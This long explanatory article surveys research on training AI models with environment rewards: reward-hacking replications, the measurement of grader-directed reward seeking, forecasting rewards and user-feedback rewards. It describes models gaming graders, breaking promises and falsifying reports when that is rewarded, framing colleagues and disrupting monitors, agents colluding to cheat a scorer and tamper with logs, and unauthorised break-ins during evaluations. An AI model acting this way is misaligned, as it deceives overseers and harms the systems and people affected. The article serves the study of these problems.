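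Golechha and colleagues got results somewhere in between. They copied Anthropic's design with open tools, using two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. The tasks were competitive programming problems that allowed the same three hacks. The researchers removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, which made hacking more consistent, presumably because honest attempts then earned little reward.

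The table shows some of their most misaligned runs. The overall score matches the average of the six evaluations, including one in which the model can frame a colleague and one in which it can disrupt a monitor. All figures are percentages of misaligned responses.

| How the model learned about the hacks | Model | Overall | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0 | 18 | 1 |
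| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1 | 4 | 18 |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Both | Olmo 7B | 14.8 | 71 | 3 |

The evaluation for framing a colleague accounts for most of the higher scores. In the run with an overall score of 12.8%, the other five evaluations average about 2.4%. The researchers also trained comparison models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. The Olmo 7B comparison model also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the effect of hacking on Olmo 7B is less certain. The rise for Olmo 32B was statistically significant. When GPT-OSS 120b learned about the hacks from both sources, its overall score fell.

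Golechha and colleagues also found that a model penalised for moving away from its starting point still learned to hack, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, the model reasoned openly about the hack and was more misaligned afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not described this difference. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model which hacks without mentioning it has memorised the trick, and so has learned less about cheating in general. If so, the penalty limits that learning, but anyone who reads the reasoning to look for cheating will find nothing.

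### Why the experiments disagree

The findings disagree partly because the researchers tested different things. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no reward to gain, and so did the two models in the Redwood-mentored study. That study did find more reward seeking after training, especially on tasks that resembled the training tasks or made the scoring obvious. In both cases, then, cheating stayed tied to reward, and the results differ mainly in how far the models would go to get it. MacDiarmid and colleagues, by contrast, reported sabotage and lying.

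Their use of synthetic documents could explain some of it. Hu, Wright and colleagues showed in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which discuss a model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating any hacks, can increase or decrease how much it hacks. Such documents may also teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a certain kind of AI system, perhaps a malicious one, in which case learning to cheat would lead the model to adopt that system's other traits too. In the UK replication, training on the documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b before any reinforcement learning. But some misalignment also appeared in the runs that used only prompts, so the documents can't be the whole explanation.

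The models' earlier training probably matters too. Anthropic began with a model that had only learned to predict text, while Kimi and GPT-OSS had already been through their developers' post-training, which may have separated cheating on tests from malice in general. Both models still developed emergent misalignment when the Redwood-mentored team trained them to imitate insecure code. But reinforcement learning may affect a model's character differently from imitation, because the model practises on its own attempts, which start out in its existing character.

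Another possible explanation is how much the hacks vary between tasks. A model that can use the same three hacks everywhere might come to treat cheating as part of its character, while one that needs a different hack for each task might learn only those hacks. The Redwood-mentored team doubts this explanation because Anthropic's production environments were probably at least as varied as its own. The team also acknowledges that its training may have been too short or poorly tuned, and that almost all its tasks were software engineering.

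No experiment has changed these factors one at a time on the same model. An informative test would use the same pretrained model and environments, and vary only whether the model was first trained on text about reward hacking. The evidence so far suggests that rewarding hacks reliably teaches hacking and can teach a model to pursue reward by harmful means. Whether it also produces general malice depends on details that nobody has identified.

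### Measuring reward seeking

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows reward seeking directly. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training was asked for a random odd number and given stray data that seemed to describe a grader rewarding even numbers, and it answered 4. Models can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In tests designed to reveal reward seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two such versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

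OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a model behaves differently when its beliefs about the grader change. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. GPT-5.5 suspected one and wrote its code in the style the user wanted. One model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so it appeared loyal to the user even though it was seeking reward.

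The researchers therefore instilled the beliefs through synthetic documents. They made two copies of the same model. One trained on documents in which the grader prefers a certain feature, such as a compact way of building lists in Python, and another party, such as the user, prefers the alternative. The other copy trained on the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (how often the feature appears when the grader prefers it) − (how often it appears when the other party prefers it)

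Suppose a model follows the grader in 60% of cases and the user in 20%, and otherwise ignores both. It uses the feature in that 60% of cases when the grader prefers it, and in that 20% when the user does. Its behaviour in the remaining 20% is the same for both copies and cancels out, so the gap is 40 percentage points. A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both parties or follows them equally often, and a negative gap means that it favours the user.

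The researchers applied this to several checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across three features of coding style and 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so reinforcement learning had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

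The same method gave a more worrying result on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap (points) |
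|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint was honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so an honesty test that it recognised as graded would have shown its most honest behaviour. A second evaluation, in which the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than it had before. The researchers think this is because all the documents draw attention to honesty, so they compare two copies of the model instead of relying on one.

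To check the method, they trained three copies of GPT-OSS 120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested it on reward hackers that Redwood Research had independently trained from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. Hacking training raised GPT-OSS's grader gap from 33 to 86 points. Kimi's changed far less, which fits Højmark and colleagues' description of it as the weaker hacker. So GPT-OSS had become much more sensitive to graders, even though the Redwood-mentored study found almost no misconduct on its misalignment evaluations.

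The o3 results come from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce them on Olmo 3 by comparing published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ too much for this to overturn the original finding, but it is evidence against the idea that any training on automatic checks produces a reward seeker.

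### Why training might favour reward seeking

Training strengthens whatever leads to high scores, so reward seeking can spread only if it helps the model score well or occurs alongside something that does. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model from March 2026, suggests that reward seeking is more likely to spread when training is more varied.

Simple arithmetic shows how training on a wide variety of tasks could favor reasoning about the grader over task-specific tricks, even if that reasoning is rarer at first. Suppose each task has its own trick, which the model tries in 1% of its attempts. Reasoning about the grader works on every task, but the model tries it in only 0.01% of attempts. If a batch of 10,000 attempts covers 10 tasks, the model tries each trick about 10 times and grader reasoning about once. If the batch covers 1,000 tasks, it tries each trick only 0.1 times on average,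 but still tries grader reasoning about once. At 100 tasks, it tries each trick about as often as grader reasoning. If grader reasoning starts out ten times rarer, that point comes at 1,000 tasks.

If this holds for large models, adding more kinds of environment has a drawback, because the model practices a general strategy of doing what the grader rewards in all of them. The arithmetic doesn't account for the possibility that a trick learned on one task also works on another. It also assumes that the model can work out what each grader rewards, which the models in the Redwood-mentored study often failed to do.

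Showing that a trait became more common doesn't explain why. Suppose a coding model runs the tests in half of its attempts. Those attempts pass 80% of the time, and the rest pass 40% of the time. The model mentions the grader in half of the attempts where it runs the tests and in a tenth of the others. Attempts that mention the grader then pass 73% of the time, and attempts that don't pass 54% of the time, even though mentioning the grader has no effect on the result. Training will probably make the model mention the grader more often, and a researcher could mistake this for the cause of its success.

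Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for separating such influences. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it across several training pipelines and models. They aim to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can remove those pressures during training. Such measurements could also help settle the disagreement over emergent misalignment, which so far rests on comparisons between experiments that differ in many ways at once.

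### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented real case of agents taking extreme measures for a score is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved. OpenAI defined the period that counted as the incident and redacted parts of the report, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

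The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the investigation, within four hours they developed a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

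noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR counted more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. In METR's reconstruction, the agents' main goal was to learn how the scorer worked. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so a transcript is not always reliable evidence of what an agent did or why.

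If METR is right about the motive, the agents were seeking reward in the sense used by Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, because they reasoned about the scorer and acted on their conclusions. That describes their behaviour during the evaluation but doesn't explain how it arose. Meinke attributes the break-in to training. He argues that OpenAI had surely never rewarded its agents for breaking into another company, so they must have generalised from a broader pursuit of reward.

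Hacker-Opus makes that explanation more plausible, since it attacked Hugging Face in a simulation after Anthropic had rewarded it for cheating. But it is a different company's model, and Anthropic had chosen its environments because they were hackable. Rewarding cheating may also not be the only way to produce such an agent, since one that is merely very persistent might attack whatever stands between it and a finished task. To identify the cause, investigators would need to examine how OpenAI trained the agents. METR has called for independent investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, as The Decoder reports, and says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

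After four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic looked for a cause in its own training. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models repeatedly acted recklessly in pursuing the task and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't.

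Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause for this biased reasoning. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common as training progressed, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models misbehaved only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the lower figure may not predict what they would do on a real network.

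## Forecasting: real events as the reward

Many of the hacks described so far worked because the model could get at the tests or influence the grader. A model that forecasts an election usually can't do either, because the vote doesn't depend on what it writes. Developers can ask the model for a probability, score it against what happens, and use the score as the reward. The method is attractive for scalable oversight because nobody has to know the right answer when the model makes its forecast. It works just as well for a model that forecasts better than any human judge.

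### How an event becomes a reward

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write forecasting questions from news stories. One question is who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. It comes with the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, and a rule that an announcement by Ukraine's parliament settles the question. The forecasting model receives the question and some news articles published at least a month before the resolution date. It gives a name and a probability that the name is right, and another language model checks the name against the answer.

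Developers seldom wait for the event being forecast. They can use events that have already happened but came after they stopped collecting training text, because the model has little or no information about them. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment that does wait for live outcomes, and its agents' forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training.

### Why honesty gets the best score

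The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so the reward is the negative of the score. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
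| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

More generally, if the true chance is q, then

average score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only p, and the first term is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% therefore expects to do best by reporting 70%. Scores with this property are called strictly proper scoring rules. Another strictly proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

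The second term rewards research. Suppose better evidence shows that half of these 70% events have a 90% chance and the other half have a 50% chance. The expected penalty for honest forecasts is then 0.09 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.17, compared with 0.21 before.

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't encourage a model to report honest probabilities, because the reward is the same whether it reports 70% or 100%. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model this way, its confidence became so unreliable that it would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence. When they used only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, which safely scored about zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right averages just 0.01 under that score, so guessing was barely better than answering "Unknown".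 Adding a point for each correct answer raised that average to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

The training algorithm can also spoil the incentive, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the model makes two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.8. Both are equally far off, so training shouldn't favour either. If the event happens, the 0.8 forecast beats the group average by 0.06. If the event doesn't happen, that forecast falls short by 0.14. These balance out on average, since 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14. But dividing by the standard deviation turns the gaps into +1 and −1, so the 0.8 forecast gets an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training pushes the model towards certainty. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this division can distort forecasts with any number of possible outcomes. In their experiments,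 the division made the model's probabilities worse, though the model picked the right outcome about as often. Forecasting researchers now commonly leave the division out.

### Two experiments from one company

Researchers at the company Lightning Rod Labs led two of the main experiments. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet money on events. Further runs added about 100,000 questions generated by the company's software. They gave the model news headlines from before a chosen date and trained it on the questions only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have learned the answers.

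With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share was 7.9%, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or became gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such answers. They got their best Brier score with another algorithm, ReMax, which also doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

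*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions, using the log score as the reward. A separate language model read later news to decide what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. The researchers tested the trained model on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

The table below also gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the probabilities a model reports and how often the events happen. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 30% of them don't happen, so calibration can be measured only over many forecasts.

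| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 293 from Metaculus | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | After training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
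| 500 generated | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | After training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Training clearly helped, but the models started out weak. The untrained Qwen3-32B scored hardly better than 0.25, which is the score for always answering 50%. The 14B model's lead over o1 depended on the extra questions and on combining seven forecasts. With only the Polymarket questions, it scored 0.199, about the same as o1. No model came close to the accuracy of the market price.

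Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading on the Polymarket questions. The model bought one share on each, at the market price plus a cent for costs, and would have made $52 on $433 staked, a return of 12%. The same strategy would have made $39 with o1's forecasts. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market put the chance between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. Larger bets would also have moved the prices.

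Lightning Rod Labs has a commercial interest in these results. It describes its question generator as proprietary, and *Future-as-Label* links to the company's platform for generating this kind of data.

### What other groups found

Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 forecasting questions. On 302 later questions, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS 120B, a model about 15 times its size. Its confidence also became more reliable on tests of general knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting.

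Ye and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Amazon, trained an agent that searches for its own evidence and forecasts the same event on several dates. The share of questions on which its top choice was right rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, though its probabilities were still worse than the human crowd's. To separate finding evidence from using it, the researchers then gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model's Brier score, which adds up the errors for every possible outcome, was better by about 0.06. Switching from the untrained model's articles to the trained model's improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. More than half of the 0.06 advantage remained when neither model had any articles, so training probably helped in large part by teaching the model to choose sensible probabilities.

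Ye and colleagues also applied Chandak's method to their own base model. Training helped on one set of questions, but on the other the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.731 to 0.765. The method's benefits therefore seem to depend on the setup.

In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that training raised GPT-OSS 120B's score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, just above the best general models. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. But the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025 and the training questions ran until December 2025, so training may have taught the model about events it then had to predict. The post also reports that the best AI systems already rivalled top human forecasters in a major Metaculus tournament. Mantic's own entry,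 which beat most of the professionals there in autumn 2025, used general models with no forecasting training.

### When the answer leaks

Training on past events rewards forecasting only if the model can't find out the answer. Many researchers have relied on search engines' date filters to hide later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On 93 questions with such a page, GPT-OSS 120B had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with serious leaks.

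The leaks took several forms. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that included launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages gave the wrong date for their last update. A page could also leak information by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

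Questions can also leak their own answers. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' software selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the text. The researchers rewrote or removed these questions and took their news from fixed monthly archives.

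Sometimes a forecaster can infer the answer to a question from the fact that the question has already been resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test of resolved questions, the answer must be no.

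The model's training data may also cover later events than its developers think. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that modern language models asked to read old central-bank statements recall economic outcomes that came later. *Future-as-Label* assumes that its training events happened after Qwen3's knowledge cut-off. But Chandak and colleagues note that there is no official cut-off date for Qwen3, which came out in April 2025, two months after the test period began. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it hadn't memorized many answers, but it may have memorized some.

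Training can also leak answers, because a model that learns who won an election can use that knowledge on a later training question about who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then trains only on short-range forecasts, because it has always just learned the latest news.

### Noisy outcomes and chosen questions

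Even without leaks, one outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.9 scores better than the correct forecast of 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The correct forecast scores better by 0.04 on average, but that gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions of this kind. Real questions are often linked, which makes the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who treats one result of a close election as certain and bases every other forecast on it. That forecaster has about a 50% chance of an excellent score.

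Developers can't reward a forecast about 2040 until 2040, so this delay limits which questions they can use. The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* covered events only days to weeks ahead, but supervisors often care about slower effects, such as whether a policy works over ten years.

They may also care about rare disasters, but the Brier score gives forecasters very little incentive to estimate small probabilities accurately. If a disaster has a 1% chance, a forecaster who always says 0 scores 0.0100 on average, barely worse than the 0.0099 for one who honestly says 1%. The log score penalises false certainty far more heavily, but Mantic found that training on it was less stable.

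People or their software still have to choose the questions and decide how each one resolves. Chandak and colleagues' software generated about 745,000 questions and kept only 7%. News stories mostly cover things that happened, so questions based on them can be oddly specific. Paleka and colleagues found one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Resolutions can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one automated method and note that Polymarket has settled some questions incorrectly.

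### Forecasts that change events

The argument for honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the forecast, the chance of a run is

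f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast matches the real chance of a run at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of those would be honest. An honest forecast of 10% has an average Brier score of 0.09. A dishonest forecast of 100% raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and has an average score of 0.054, better than any other forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which an honest forecast exists but a dishonest one scores better.

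Training on past events doesn't directly reward a model for influencing events through its forecasts, because a forecast can't change something that has already happened. The incentive appears when people see the model's forecasts before the event and developers then reward the model based on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues find that some ways of repeatedly retraining a forecaster lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. But an honest forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run can still make the run likely, when a forecast of 10% would also have been honest and would probably have prevented it.

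Even arbitrary forecasts can influence people. In an experiment with 201 people, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested an AI system that always predicted the same choice in a repeated game. When that choice was to take two boxes instead of one, the system's accuracy rose over time because participants adapted their behaviour. From the results alone, the system might have seemed to be getting better at forecasting.

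A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. If every high forecast triggers effective measures and every low one lets cases rise, no single forecast can be right. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct if the forecasts affect cases only through the government's decision.

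### Choices nobody made

The government will either impose distancing or not, so only one of those two forecasts can be scored. This lets the forecaster cheat. Suppose policy A has a 60% chance of success, policy B has a 5% chance, and officials choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, officials choose A and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0% for A and 5% for B, officials choose B and the average score improves to 0.0475. Officials never try A, so the false forecast can't be checked against an outcome.

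Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes this as an incentive to steer people towards more predictable actions. In an older solution, decision-makers choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being tested. This sometimes requires them to pick an option they expect to be worse, which would be hard to justify for a medical treatment. To avoid this, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes that forecasters predict a stand-in for the outcome. Hudson proposes making several forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss, and proves that this removes the incentive to steer the decision. His experiments used only a toy environment.

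Past events also show only what followed from the choices people made. If an AI adviser recommends a policy and correctly forecasts that it will succeed, the outcome supports the forecast but doesn't show whether another policy would have done better.

A correct forecast can also lead to a bad decision. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model becomes even better at distinguishing patients who will survive six months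 from those who won't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, its use hasn't changed patients' outcomes. A model that helps doctors save patients it predicted would die will therefore look less accurate afterwards.

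## User reactions as the reward

A forecast can affect its own score only if people hear it and act on it, but a chatbot trained on its users' reactions can always affect its reward, because the person who supplies the reward has just read what it wrote.

Ordinary use produces huge numbers of user reactions. People press a thumbs-up button, accept or delete a suggested edit, ask the same question again in different words, come back the next day, or buy what an advertisement describes. Companies already record much of this, so training on it costs them little.

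User reactions fall somewhere between preference labels and the automatic checks described so far. They count as environment feedback because developers observe what people do for their own reasons instead of asking them to compare two answers. But a thumbs-up is still an opinion, so it is weaker evidence that the model's work was useful than code that a programmer keeps in a project. Even that code may have bugs the programmer hasn't found yet.

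### Feedback in the next message

Few users press feedback buttons, but many react in what they write next. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such reactions in 223 conversations with chatbots. They found 101 reactions across 77 of the conversations and sorted them into five kinds.

| What the user does | Typical wording | Cases |
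|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I meant the other file" | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Approves | "Thank you!" | 9 |

To collect feedback on a larger scale, they described these categories to a language model and asked it to copy out any passage that matched one. On the hand-labelled conversations, 58 of the 134 passages it picked were right, and it missed 43 real cases. The method produced about 174,000 examples from a million conversations, with roughly 15 negative examples for every positive one. Users have little reason to thank a model, but correcting it may get them a better response.

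The researchers then trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had approved of. A human annotator preferred the trained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the starting models had only learned to predict text, so almost any set of decent chatbot answers might have improved them.

Later results were less encouraging. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of user feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attributed such results partly to the AI judges that researchers use to measure improvement. They planted errors in good answers and asked a model to improve the answers. It fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. When only the version written with feedback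 fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that version just 54.6% of the time.

On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89%. This result is weaker because "fixed" meant that the new answer dealt with the user's complaint, and only one version had seen that complaint. Human checkers also agreed poorly with the automatic measure. Only about half of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan has given useful feedback, but a model shouldn't conclude that all pasta recipes should be vegan.

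It is also possible to train on the user's next message without turning it into a score. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), the researchers show the model the user's reply and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer:

advantage = log(probability after seeing the reply / probability before)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint cuts the probability of the first extra word from 60% to 6%, that word's advantage is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, and training makes it less likely. The complaint barely affects the probability of "yes", so training hardly changes it. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after training on 14,000 real conversations, with small gains on other tests. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that,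 under idealised assumptions, this method maximises whatever the replying user wants, so it teaches the model to agree if the user wants agreement.

### Accepted code at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

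average reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions people didn't want.

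In March 2026, Cursor described doing the same with Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns billions of tokens of live use into rewards, updates the model, tests it, and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error.

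Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first was to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands in a set format, and Cursor was discarding any example with an invalid command. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success is worth −0.6 on average, while a discarded example is worth 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

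Composer's other way of exploiting the reward was to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often the right response to a vague request, so no single example looked like cheating. Cursor noticed the pattern because it was monitoring how often the model edited code, and it changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because real users have work to do and notice when a model isn't helping. That is plausible for these two hacks, which exploited Cursor's scoring rules rather than its users, but less plausible for hacks that make users happier.

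### Hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model and tested them on real users. The versions had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts.

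| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The reward therefore depended on a tiny and probably unusual share of replies. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

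People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model correctly learned this pattern, but a farewell is mostly a sign that a pleasant conversation is ending rather than what made it pleasant. As a result, the trained models started saying goodbye too early, and the version that gave hearts the most weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

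The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals because users seldom reward them. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell alongside the 28% gain, although Han and colleagues write that they maintained both.

### The GPT-4o update

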